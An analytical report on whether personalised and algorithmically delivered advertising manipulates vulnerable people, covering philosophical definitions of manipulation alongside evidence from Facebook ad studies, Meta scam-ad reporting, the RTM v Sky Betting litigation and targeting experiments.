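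Susser and colleagues argue that open temptation isn't manipulation. If the target can't resist it, it is coercion, and if she can but gives in, she has simply acted on bad reasons. This division doesn't fit addiction well, because someone may resist on 29 evenings and give in on the thirtieth. But the dispute is partly about what counts as "manipulation", since Susser and colleagues allow that open influence can be wrong for other reasons.

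Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be successfully hidden, a customer who sees through the trick has not been manipulated, so whether a firm has manipulated anyone depends on how alert its customers are. This objection doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. He fears that governments using this definition would teach the public to spot tricks instead of stopping firms from using them. Susser and colleagues can avoid most of this objection because they mainly assess what they call manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A lender that secretly times its ads to overdrafts is following such a practice even if one borrower notices.

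Another difficulty, raised by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is how much a firm or government would have to reveal. Must a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets also explain the psychology that makes them effective? Susser and colleagues reply that it need not, because an ordinary smoker can work out roughly why the pictures are there. It would be different if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures in order to get smokers to drink instead. Advertisers could meet this standard fairly easily. People need a roughly correct idea of why they are seeing an ad, which the shoe buyer has and the pregnant customer lacks, but they don't need an account of the model's calculations.

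### Falling short of one's own standards

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) implies that even an open offer of a free bet can be manipulative. Noggle compares a manipulator to someone adjusting three levers inside another person, for belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant to her decision. Desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. Someone manipulates her if he tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting, openly or not. One of Noggle's examples is Satan tempting Christ, who is fasting, to turn stones into bread.

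The man who is trying to stop gambling believes he has more reason to stay away than to bet. A bookmaker that knows this and sends the bonus to make him want to bet anyway is manipulating him. The shoe buyer already thinks she has a reason to buy shoes, so the ad encourages something she already meant to do. The pram ad also seems acceptable, since a pregnant woman has good reason to think about prams. The shop may have violated her privacy by using her purchases to work out that she was pregnant, but on this account that isn't manipulation.

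Whether the loan ad is manipulative depends largely on how it uses her worry. Noggle describes a couple, Jack and Jill, discussing whose family to visit over the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, because she gives in more easily when she is anxious. Jill's job has nothing to do with the holidays, whereas an overdraft is highly relevant to a loan. An ad that plainly stated the interest rate could help the consumer focus on what matters, but one with a countdown clock and the rate in small print would use her anxiety to distract her from the fact she most needs.

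This account raises the question of whose standards count. Noggle judges by what the manipulator believes to be ideal, so a seller who sincerely believes in his useless vitamin pills doesn't manipulate the people he talks into buying them. This excuses honest mistakes, but it also gives sellers a reason not to find out whether their products work. The philosopher Anne Barnhill instead asks whether the person being influenced falls short of the ideals in ways typically against her own interest.

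Susser and colleagues object that Noggle's account is too broad, because it includes the friends who openly parade martinis, and too narrow, because it leaves out the friends who secretly steer the drinker towards a better decision. Nagging is a further problem, because people can give in to it without acquiring a false belief or misplaced emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle answered this problem in 2025 with a broader theory, in which manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, including acting against their own better judgement. That covers a gambler who bets after his tenth reminder in a week, even though he still believes he shouldn't.

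### Reflection, and firms that profit from its absence

Sunstein, best known for his work on "nudging" people by changing how choices are presented, treats manipulation as a matter of degree. Susser and colleagues quote his definition, by which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation.

This fits the fact that the same loan can have a better or a worse ad. "Cash in ten minutes", with a single button, gives a tired woman almost nothing to reflect on. An ad that shows the total cost and lets her cancel the next day gives her more. A free bet that expires at midnight does badly by this standard, even if the bookmaker hides nothing. The pram ad does well because it doesn't reduce the customer's ability to think about prams. A photograph of a shoe prompts hardly any reflection, but few people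 need to deliberate much over a $90 purchase.

The problem is that "sufficiently" is a value judgement. Susser and colleagues point out that Sunstein himself thinks hidden manipulation might be justified to save a kidnapping victim. But if it is justified, the rescuers presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as they ought to have, so by Sunstein's definition they didn't manipulate him. Klenk objects that people often have good reasons to act without reflecting, as when someone buys a cold drink on a hot day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sunstein's more recent view that a precise definition may be impossible and that an approximate one is good enough for a legal right against manipulation. This is reasonable for regulators, since they can require more reflection for a loan than for shoes. The law has its own test, though, which doesn't simply follow any of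 these accounts.

Ryan Calo's article "Digital Market Manipulation" (2014) explains why firms might look for moments when people think less carefully. Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar had already described how sellers exploit cognitive biases, which they called market manipulation. Zardiashvili's *Power and dignity* (2024) gives an example from the diet pill trade. After news reports about the dangers of the stimulant ephedra, some makers labelled their pills "ephedra-free", although the pills had never contained any. The label was true, but it made the pills seem safer than before.

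That trick works the same way on everyone who walks past the shelf. Calo worries that a firm with enough data can learn when and how a particular customer is irrational, and can bring such moments about. Firms, he writes, will be able to "create suckers, rather than waiting for one to be born". He describes how they could use online experiments to fit the pitch to each person. They could also nudge people into revealing more than they intended, and use what they learn to make the next nudge more effective.

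Calo argues that these abilities become dangerous when combined with a conflict of interest. The bookmaker gains when the man loses, and a lender can gain from a loan that leaves its customer worse off. The shoe shop has more to lose from a bad fit, because the customer may return the shoes and not come back. Conflicts of interest therefore separate the loan and the bet from the shoes and the prams better than hidden personalisation does. Susser and colleagues reply that the harm is more than lost money. The drinker's friends had her interests at heart, but they still took a decision out of her hands. Conflicts of interest are also everywhere in commerce, since every seller would like a higher price. A conflict points most strongly to manipulation when there is also evidence that the firm set out to find the customer's weak moment.

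### When nobody intended it

As the overdraft example showed, an ad system may find a person's weak moment without anyone at the lender or the platform knowing. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation requires someone who intends the influence to be hidden. People expect not to notice many causes of their behaviour, but they don't expect somebody to be meddling. Noggle's early account also requires an attempt to influence someone. On either view, an ad that a marketer timed to the overdraft could be manipulative, while an identical ad that software timed the same way would not be. The woman couldn't tell the two ads apart, and she would pay the same interest on the loan.

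The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to respond. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and accept that software doesn't manipulate. One could say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. Or one could hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care. People already judge each other in something like this last way. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by aiming to get what she wants and being reckless about how she gets it. Kate Manne imagines a woman, Joan, whose extravagant presents make the relatives who neglect her feel guilty, though she never consciously intended this.

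Klenk's own definition of manipulation requires an aim but no plan to deceive or harm. Someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing it, and would have used it even if it had revealed none. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now calls this indifference, because his earlier word, "carelessness", made people think of laziness. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI makes unwitting manipulation more likely, even by people with no malign intentions.

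The ad auction fits this definition closely, since giving people good reasons helps an ad only if it raises the ad's score. AdLlama's training was similar, because an ad that gave a good reason earned the same reward as one that merely triggered an urge, if both were predicted to get equally many clicks. On Klenk's account, then, a company can manipulate the overdrawn woman without knowing that she is overdrawn, because choosing a method that takes no account of her reasons is enough.

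But the shoe ad and the pram ad come out of the same auction, so on Klenk's definition they are manipulative too. Klenk can accept this because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral description. Parents manipulate small children in his sense, and he suspects that this is often permissible. But then calling an ad manipulative no longer shows that anything is wrong with it, and we need a further test to separate the shoe ad from the betting ad. His definition may also fail to count a careful exploiter as manipulative, such as a lender that insists on giving borrowers true and relevant reasons but sends them only at hours when people are bad at comparing interest rates.

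Intent matters much more for blame than for the harm to the woman. It can also arise after a campaign has started. If the lender discovers that its automated campaign does best among overdrawn people near midnight, and that many of them soon regret the loan, continuing to run it unchanged is a deliberate choice.

### The case for relevant ads

Advertising can help the people who see it. In the economist's ideal market, as Zardiashvili describes it, people learn from ads about products that meet their preferences, and personalisation should make this more efficient. The runner spends less time searching. The pregnant customer may learn about things she didn't know she would need, and a small firm that makes prams for twins can find the few parents who want one. Even the loan ad could save the borrower money if the overdraft would cost more. Ads also fund free services that people can use even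 if they couldn't afford a subscription.

These benefits are real, but they are a weaker defence of personalised advertising than they may seem. Zard recounts that when Google adopted targeted advertising, higher click rates were offered as evidence that the ads were relevant. By that measure, a free bet is extremely relevant to a man who can't stop gambling, so the defence needs evidence of benefit other than clicks. Free services need advertising, but not necessarily ads chosen using personal data. A site can also sell contextual ads, which are matched to the page rather than the reader, so that a running magazine's website shows shoes to everyone. Behavioural ads brought Google higher click rates than its other formats. The argument from free services therefore applies only to the extra income from using personal data, not to all advertising income.

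Defenders also point out that ordinary advertising has always appealed to emotion. Zardiashvili describes a 1931 toilet paper ad that showed a surgeon above the words "The trouble began with the harsh toilet tissue". Noggle's own list of manipulative acts includes a car ad suggesting that the buyer will become young, vigorous and sexy. If that ad is manipulative, so is much television advertising, and personalised ads may be no worse. The philosopher Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very rarely manipulates anyone, and in 1997 Michael Phillips collected extensive evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power. The writer Sarah Skwire has criticised two economists for inferring manipulation from choices they consider irrational. Her warning applies particularly to loans, since someone with little money may have good reasons to borrow on terms that a professor would refuse.

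Ads don't have to contain only facts. Emotional appeals can be honest, and people have learned to discount the usual exaggerations, a scepticism that marketing researchers call persuasion knowledge. It helps a viewer judge a glamorous car ad, but it helps much less with the loan ad, which may look entirely ordinary. The loan ad's timing is suspicious, and the woman can't see how the platform chose when to show it.

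A platform might also argue that it can't avoid influencing her, because some ad has to fill the space at 11.40 pm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with a story about a crowded subway train. Jones can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

### Three questions to ask about an ad

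Barnhill suggests that in practice, agreeing on a definition of manipulation often matters less than identifying what people object to in a particular influence and asking whether that is a problem. Three questions do this for ads. Would the person accept the reason for showing her this ad if she knew it? Would she later regret her choice? Does the ad work better when her judgement is worse? The answers for the four cases are guesses, but they show where the three questions lead to different conclusions.

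| | Would accept the reason | Would regret the choice | Works better when judgement is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes after a search | Probably | Seldom | Slightly, if at all |
| Prams after an inferred pregnancy | Often not | Seldom | Probably not |
| Loan after an overdraft | Probably not | Depends on the cost and the alternatives | Perhaps, but her need is also greater |
| Free bet for a man trying to stop | Not on a calm day | Usually | Yes |

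The question about acceptance is closest to the view of Susser and colleagues, who care whether people can stand behind their decisions. The answer can depend on when someone asks. The gambler might gladly agree at midnight to bonuses based on his betting history and be horrified the next morning. People can also reject a reason that didn't affect their judgement, as the pregnant customer may.

Regret is easier to measure, but almost every product has some buyers who regret it, so comparing regret rates is better than setting a limit. In the earlier example, the share of loan clicks the woman would regret rises from 20% on an ordinary afternoon to 47% after the overdraft, which is a warning sign. But regret also depends on luck. A gambler whose free bet wins $500 may be delighted, though the bookmaker exploited him just as much as if he had lost.

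To find out whether an ad depends on poor judgement, a company would have to measure how much the ad changes people's behaviour. Suppose that when the gambler is rested, he has a 5% chance of betting that evening without the bonus and a 7% chance with it. After several drinks, those chances rise to 10% and 25%. The bonus adds two percentage points when he is thinking clearly and fifteen when he isn't, which suggests that it works mainly by exploiting his state. An ad for taxis outside a bar may also work best on drunk people, but it helps them get home safely. The pattern counts against an ad only when the ad leads people towards something they would reject when sober.

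The three questions have similar answers for the shoes and the bet. The pram ad does badly only on acceptance, so whether it is manipulative depends on whether a hidden reason alone is enough. Susser and colleagues would say it is, if the shop meant to hide the reason. On Noggle's account, the ad still seems acceptable.

The loan is hard to judge for a different reason, which is that we don't know why the ad works. The woman is both short of money and tired, and either could explain it. A lender could separate the two by randomly assigning overdrawn customers to see the ad at noon, at 11.40 pm or not at all. If the ad leads to about as many extra loans at noon as at night, and night-time borrowers regret them no more often, her need for money is the likelier explanation. If most of the extra loans come at night and the borrowers soon regret them, the lender is profiting from their tiredness.

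## What have real advertising systems been shown to do to vulnerable people?

To show that a real ad system exploits vulnerable people, an investigator has to establish that they see more harmful ads than other people do, that the platform's software is the reason, and that they end up worse off. Each claim needs its own evidence. Older people might see more scam ads only because scammers ask to reach them, and people can see scam ads without losing money. The public evidence comes from a panel of Facebook users, leaked documents, a lawsuit, a whistleblower and some shopping experiments, and none of these sources establishes all three claims.

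### Who sees the ads that people distrust

Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, paid Facebook users in the US to install a browser extension that recorded the ads in their news feeds. Each person took part for three months, between November 2021 and September 2022. Of the 184 people who enrolled, 132 contributed at least 30 ads. The researchers and two hired students sorted 32,587 ads by hand. To check whether an ad was deceptive, they visited the advertiser's website and read its reviews.

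The researchers also asked participants about ads from their own feeds. People disliked about half of the deceptive ads (such as offers of a guaranteed monthly income), the clickbait, and the ads for things that Facebook's rules seem to ban, such as unsafe supplements. They disliked 44% of ads on subjects that Facebook restricts as sensitive, including loans, gambling and weight loss. Ali and colleagues call these four categories "problematic". People disliked only 29% of ordinary ads.

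Problematic ads made up 12% of the ads the average participant saw, but some people saw far more of them than others. 36 participants received 80% of all displays of deceptive ads, compared with 60 participants for the same share of ordinary ads.

To find out whether advertisers or Facebook caused such differences, Ali and colleagues separately analysed the ads that used Facebook's default targeting, about a fifth of the total. This setting makes all 267 million adult US users eligible to see an ad, so the advertiser's targeting can't explain why one group sees it more than another. The table gives the differences between groups in percentage points, after adjusting for other traits.

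| Group and type of ad | All ads | Ads open to every US adult |
|---|---|---|
| Born before 1980: all problematic ads | +5.1 | +7.7 |
| Born before 1980: clickbait | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Women: all problematic ads | −6.4 | −5.9 |
| Black participants: clickbait | +1.3 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Hispanic participants: deceptive ads | +0.5 (not significant) | +2.8 |

The result for older people is the most convincing. Among ads open to everyone, about 19% of those shown to a white man without a degree born in 1980 or later were problematic, compared with about 27% for a similar man born earlier. Advertisers' targeting can't explain that gap, so Facebook's delivery probably contributed to it. Advertisers also added to older people's exposure, since those behind deceptive ads and clickbait included older people in their target audiences more often than ordinary advertisers did.

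The results on race and ethnicity are weaker. Ali and colleagues conclude that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them. But the two estimates, 1.3 and 1.1 points, are almost the same, and the smaller one is less precise. The finding that Facebook steered deceptive ads towards Hispanic participants depends on only 16 people.

Looking at untargeted ads also doesn't completely isolate the prediction model's effect, because who sees an ad depends partly on other advertisers' bids. If others pay more to reach young people, clickbait with low bids will be shown to older people even if the model predicts the same click rate for everyone. Ali and colleagues didn't know the advertisers' budgets, and their extension recorded only what people saw on a computer, not in the phone app.

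The study also didn't measure debt, loneliness or addiction. Age is at best a rough proxy for vulnerability, although earlier research suggests that older users may be more susceptible to clickbait and scams. Some of the "problematic" ads may also have been useful. For instance, men saw more financial ads than women did, but these ranged from high-interest loans to savings accounts. The study is good evidence that older users saw more ads of kinds that people distrust, and fairly good evidence that Facebook's ad delivery was partly responsible. It doesn't show that Facebook showed people ads at moments when they were vulnerable, or that anyone lost money.

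Together, advertisers and platforms may find vulnerable people through lookalike audiences, where an advertiser uploads a list of its customers and asks Facebook to find similar people. About a quarter of the ads on sensitive subjects other than finance used this method. If a casino uploads a list of its best customers and many are problem gamblers, Facebook may look for more problem gamblers without the casino ever having to describe one.

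### People who click on scams see more of them

According to internal Meta documents that Reuters began reporting on in November 2025, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system tries to match ads to people's interests. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the series, which won a Pulitzer Prize.

This is the clearest evidence that an optimiser can steer harmful ads towards the people who respond to them, because it comes from the company that runs the system. It matches the overdraft example, in which the software counted a regretted click as a sign of interest. But Reuters gave no figure for how many more scam ads a person sees after a click. Also, not everyone who clicks on a scam is vulnerable, since some people are just curious and a good fake can fool almost anyone.

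Meta estimated in December 2024 that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. These ads brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta also projected that ads for scams and banned goods would together produce about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a "selective view". He said the 10% estimate was too high because it included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

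Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. From 2024 it charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win an auction, which staff called a "penalty bid". Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

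Penalty bids can reduce the total number of scam ads while doing little for the people most likely to click on them, because the auction multiplies each bid by the user's predicted chance of clicking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspected scammer bids $5 a click, the penalty makes this count as $4, and a rival shoe ad is worth 6 cents. For a user with a 1.3% chance of clicking on the scam, the penalty lowers the scam ad's value from 6.5 cents to 5.2, so she sees the shoe ad. A user who has clicked on scams before may have a predicted chance of 2%. For him the value falls from 10 cents to 8, so he still sees the scam. Total reports can therefore fall even if the most susceptible users are no safer.

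The documents also suggest that Meta weighed safety against revenue. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had traced about 19% of its advertising revenue from China to scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta disbanded the team after Mark Zuckerberg became involved, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Whatever his role, the fall and rise show that a platform can greatly change how many harmful ads people see without changing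 the way it predicts clicks.

There is strong evidence that people lost money to scams on Meta's platforms, but less evidence of how much of that loss came from ads. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the US, and a British regulator linked them to 54% of losses from payment scams in 2023. Both figures could include scams that didn't use ads, such as false listings and messages from stolen accounts. One former Canadian army officer lost C$40,000 after a scammer took over a friend's Facebook account and recommended a cryptocurrency investment. No ad was involved, so his loss can't be blamed on how Meta optimises ad delivery.

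### A problem gambler as a valuable customer

One problem gambler, whom the British courts call RTM to protect his identity, opened an account with Sky Betting and Gaming in 2017. He had recovered by early 2019. He then requested the data the company held about him and sued, arguing that it had used this data to send him marketing that fed his gambling. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025), he said the emails came about twice a day.

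The trial revealed how the marketing worked. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* describes models that predicted which bingo players would try other games and flagged customers with unusually high activity, so that the company could improve the offers it made them. Computer Weekly's *High Court: Sky Betting 'parasitic' in targeting problem gambler* reports that the company kept around 500 constantly updated data points on each customer's behaviour. The judge described "something of a continuous feedback loop", in which customers' responses to marketing helped shape later marketing.

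The company also had a system to stop marketing to people at high risk, but it never flagged RTM. The judge found that the system's spending limits were too high for a man of his means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. His ruinous losses were small by a betting company's standards. The marketing models had classified him as a "high-value" customer. The company's own witnesses accepted that some of its most commercially attractive customers might also be those most at risk.

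This is strong evidence that a marketing system can treat signs of addiction as signs of a good customer. The complaint concerned emails, calls and offers on the company's own websites, so the case isn't evidence about platform auctions. RTM says the marketing made him gamble and lose more, but the trial didn't settle this. It dealt only with whether the company had broken the law, and the judge left damages for later. To prove the harm, RTM would have to show what he would have lost without the marketing, which is difficult because he was already gambling compulsively.

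In court, the dispute has mostly been about consent, which UK privacy law requires for tracking cookies and marketing emails. RTM had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie notice. In April 2018 he ticked boxes saying he had read and accepted the company's new terms and privacy notice, though he said he hadn't read the notice. The company argued that customers had always been able to choose whether to receive marketing, and that it had obtained consent for cookies in line with the norms of the time.

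In January 2025 Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled for RTM in the High Court. She asked whether he had understood and wanted what he agreed to and, if not, whether he had freely chosen not to find out. She put the burden of proof on the company. She found that his compulsion to gamble had impaired his choice, so his consent wasn't freely given. She thought the marketing encouraged the compulsion that had led him to accept it. She called the case finely balanced and limited her decision to its facts.

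The Court of Appeal set her decision aside in April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*. Lord Justice Warby held that consent is an outward act, such as ticking a box. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but courts judge this from what the company and customer communicated and from their general relationship, not from the customer's state of mind or particular vulnerability.

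Two customers might tick the same box without reading the notice. One is busy and doesn't care about marketing, while the other can't bear to wait for his next bet. Under Collins Rice's approach, the busy customer has consented but the compulsive one may not have. Under the Court of Appeal's approach, either both have consented or neither has.

Warby started from the wording of the legislation, which defines consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes, and from European rulings that looked at what companies told people and what people then did. He also argued that no company could comply with the High Court's test, because even with good notices it could never rule out that a particular customer was an addict or was being forced to agree at gunpoint. He thought Parliament, rather than data protection law, should deal with any gap in gamblers' protection. The High Court had reasoned that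 a company which profits from marketing to gamblers should bear the risk that some of them can't consent. Both positions are reasonable, but under Warby's, a consent box protects a compulsive gambler no more than it protects anyone else.

The betting company and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had proposed as a compromise that a customer's vulnerability should matter if the company knew or should have known about it. Warby rejected this as a test of consent, but suggested that using a customer's data might be unfair if the company should have known that something had compromised his ability to choose. What a company should have known could be the crucial question for automated marketing. Sky Betting's staff may not have identified RTM as an addict, but the company's software had recorded his behaviour in enough detail to rank him as a valuable customer.

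The Court of Appeal also corrected part of the factual account, finding no evidence that the company had used cookies to personalise the marketing RTM complained about. The company had built its customer profiles mainly from transactions, so restricting cookies may not solve such problems.

The case is still open. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that the court partly granted RTM permission to appeal on 28 September 2026. The issues he raised include whether consent has any subjective element. His claims that the company used his data unfairly remain undecided. For now, the case is better evidence of how the company marketed to a problem gambler than of whether that marketing was illegal.

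### Facebook's research on teenagers' moods

A document leaked from Facebook in 2017 raised the possibility of targeting advertising by how people felt. According to a report in The Australian, recounted by Strümke and colleagues, Facebook could identify users as young as 14 who felt "worthless", "insecure", "stressed" or "a failure". The document described how to reach users at "moments when young people need a confidence boost", and indicated that Facebook was interested in helping advertisers target those thinking about their looks or losing weight.

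Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and nobody had used it to target ads. But Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company could tell when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this information with advertisers. Meta rejected her testimony as false.

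The document is evidence that people at Facebook saw commercial value in young people's low moments. As a sales pitch, though, it may exaggerate what the company could do, and Strümke and colleagues note that passing moods are hard to recognise. Wynn-Williams, who worked at Facebook until 2017, went further by testifying about what the company actually did, but her account can't show how the system works now. Neither source shows how many teenagers saw an ad because they felt worthless, or what happened to those who did.

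They also describe something more deliberate than delivery optimisation. An ad auction can reach an unhappy teenager without anyone deciding to target her. If Facebook offered advertisers information about her mood, people made that decision, which would leave much less doubt about their intentions.

### What the buyer gets for her money

Personalised ads might still lead most people to better products, even if they sometimes reach people at bad moments. Advertisers have long said that they do. In 2013 a director at one online advertising company called behavioural targeting "a rare win for everyone". Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti recount the industry's argument that regulating such ads would harm consumers as well as companies in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*.

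Two experiments tested what consumers get from targeted ads. In *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2024) collected the targeted display ads that 487 people saw while browsing. Research assistants then searched Google for similar products. Each participant assessed, in random order, up to nine products drawn from their own ads, the searches and a random selection. The researchers also compared prices and seller quality. They repeated the study a year later with another 490 people.

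Products in the targeted ads tended to cost more than those in the search results, by roughly 10% according to a press report quoted in a blog item, *Online Ads Are Serving Us Lousy, Overpriced Goods*. They were also more than twice as likely to come from sellers with poor ratings from the Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that rates companies. *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers* (2023), a summary by the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, adds that participants were less familiar with the sellers in the ads, which would make a bad seller harder to spot.

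In the first study, people found the advertised products more relevant than random ones. In the second, this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for what people had already searched for. This suggests that the ads often showed people products they were already looking for, as the shoe shop's ads did, rather than introducing new ones.

Schnadower Mustri and colleagues also estimated that the overall benefit to consumers was higher for products from search results than for advertised products. But they couldn't tell whether the ads saved people much time, and a busy shopper might happily pay $99 instead of $90 to avoid a search. They also point out that large sellers dominate search results, so ads may be one of the few ways for a small seller to find customers. Some of the difference in price and quality may therefore reflect which companies need to advertise.

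The experiments compare ads with search results, not personalised ads with ads that everyone sees, so they can't show that personalisation caused the higher prices. They covered display ads in the Chrome browser, and the results may not hold for social media. The findings weaken the claim that a relevant ad is usually a good deal. But the researchers didn't select people for debt, addiction or any other vulnerability, so the findings don't show that vulnerable people get worse deals than others.

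Ads can also hurt people who never buy anything. Ali and colleagues cite a study by Gak and colleagues, which found that weight-loss ads had harmful emotional and physical effects on people with a history of dieting, eating disorders or stigma about their bodies. This is more direct evidence of harm to a vulnerable group than any sales figure, but it doesn't show whether a platform's software had singled those people out.

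Platforms do restrict some of the riskiest categories of ad. When Ali and colleagues did their study, Facebook let advertisers target weight-loss ads only at adults and required financial advertisers to be authorised by regulators. Outsiders still have little way of knowing how well such safeguards work, and the European Commission's October 2026 study of online advertising concluded that the EU's Digital Services Act had not yet made this clearer.

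## Does fitting an ad to the person work, and does it still work when they know?

Personalised advertising can exploit someone only if fitting an ad to them changes what they do. On average it does, but not by much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 702 experimental tests in which tailoring a message had a correlation of about 0.20 with people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Squaring that correlation shows that tailoring accounts for about 4% of the variation in how people respond.

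Early tests mostly took place in laboratories, with volunteers who had filled in personality questionnaires. The best-known test of whether the results hold for people scrolling through Facebook dates from 2017. It led to a dispute about whether anyone can run a fair experiment on a platform that chooses who sees each ad.

### Ads matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used Likes, the pages and topics that users had marked as interests. They chose the Likes from a database that linked millions of users' Likes to their scores on a personality test. Women who liked "Computers" or the TV series Stargate, for instance, tended to be introverted,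 and those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers then asked Facebook to show ads to people associated with at least one such Like.

Designers made ten ads for a British beauty retailer, five aimed at extraverts and five at introverts. Matz and colleagues showed both sets to both audiences for a week. They did the same for a crossword app, with one ad for people high in openness to experience (roughly, curiosity and a taste for novelty) and another for people low in it.

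| Audience | What the researchers counted | Matching ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted women | Beauty purchases per 100,000 reached | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted women | Beauty purchases per 100,000 reached | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| People low in openness | App installations per 1,000 reached | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| People high in openness | App installations per 1,000 reached | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Overall, women who saw a matching beauty ad were 54% more likely to buy than those who saw a mismatched one, with a plausible range from 25% to 90%. The absolute difference was about five purchases per 100,000 women reached. That is a tiny change in any one woman's chance of buying, but it is valuable to the retailer, which spent about £8 on advertising per purchase with matching ads and between £10 and £16 with mismatched ones.

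The 54% overstates what personalisation adds, though, because a retailer without personality data wouldn't send each group the wrong ad. It would run one set of ads for everyone. By the same figures, showing the introverted ads to both audiences would have brought 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, compared with 15.1 from matching, so matching adds about 11%.

The advantage of matching ads to personality disappears for the crossword app. People high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the ad meant for people low in openness, although that difference could easily be chance. The low-openness ad did at least as well as the high-openness ad with both audiences, so the company could have shown it to everyone without losing installs.

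The third campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience that turned out to be introverted. The company's usual text began "Ready? FIRE!", while the new text appealed mildly to tiredness, beginning "Phew! Hard day?" The new text led to 3.7 installations per 1,000 people reached, compared with 3.2 for the usual one. Because the campaign had only one audience, it is hard to tell whether the new text did better because it suited introverts or because it was a better ad in general, although Matz and colleagues report further evidence that it wasn't just more appealing in general.

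### Did Facebook spoil the experiment?

In a 2018 letter to the journal that published the study, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that people hadn't been assigned to the ads at random. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery optimisation determined which women in each audience saw which ad.

To see how much this could matter, suppose keen beauty shoppers make 40 purchases per 100,000 women whichever ad they see, and other women make 5. If Facebook happens to show one ad to a group in which 30% are keen shoppers, and the other to a group in which 15% are, the first will bring 15.5 purchases per 100,000 women and the second about 10.3. The first ad would seem to work 51% better, even though it made no difference which ad the women saw.

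Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. The beauty campaign supports them, because the introverted ads did better with introverts and the extraverted ads did better with extraverts. To produce this pattern, Facebook would have had to find keener shoppers for whichever ads matched the audience's personality. An ad that was better overall, or that the algorithm favoured, should have done better with both audiences. The result also held when the researchers adjusted for age.

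But optimisation could have enlarged a real effect. If introverts responded a little more to the matching ads in the first few hours, the system would have had more purchases to learn from and could have found people more likely to buy for the rest of the week. There were also only four combinations of audience and ad, so uneven delivery in one or two of them could have produced a crossed pattern by chance. The beauty campaign is decent evidence that matching can affect purchases, but not of how large the effect is.

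Uneven delivery later turned out to be common. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests. In these tests, Meta randomly decides which users are eligible for each ad, and its system then chooses which of those users see it. The researchers compared the people who saw each ad on age, sex and dozens of other measures that Meta uses to rank ads. In 22% of the comparisons, the gap was larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Four of the five authors worked for Meta at least part-time, and the fifth was Gordon, one of the 2018 objectors.

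Meta also offers Lift tests, which avoid the problem. The system runs the same auction for everyone, then replaces the winning ad with the runner-up for a randomly chosen control group. Both groups therefore contain the same sorts of people. Across 3,204 Lift tests, only 0.16% of the gaps passed the threshold.

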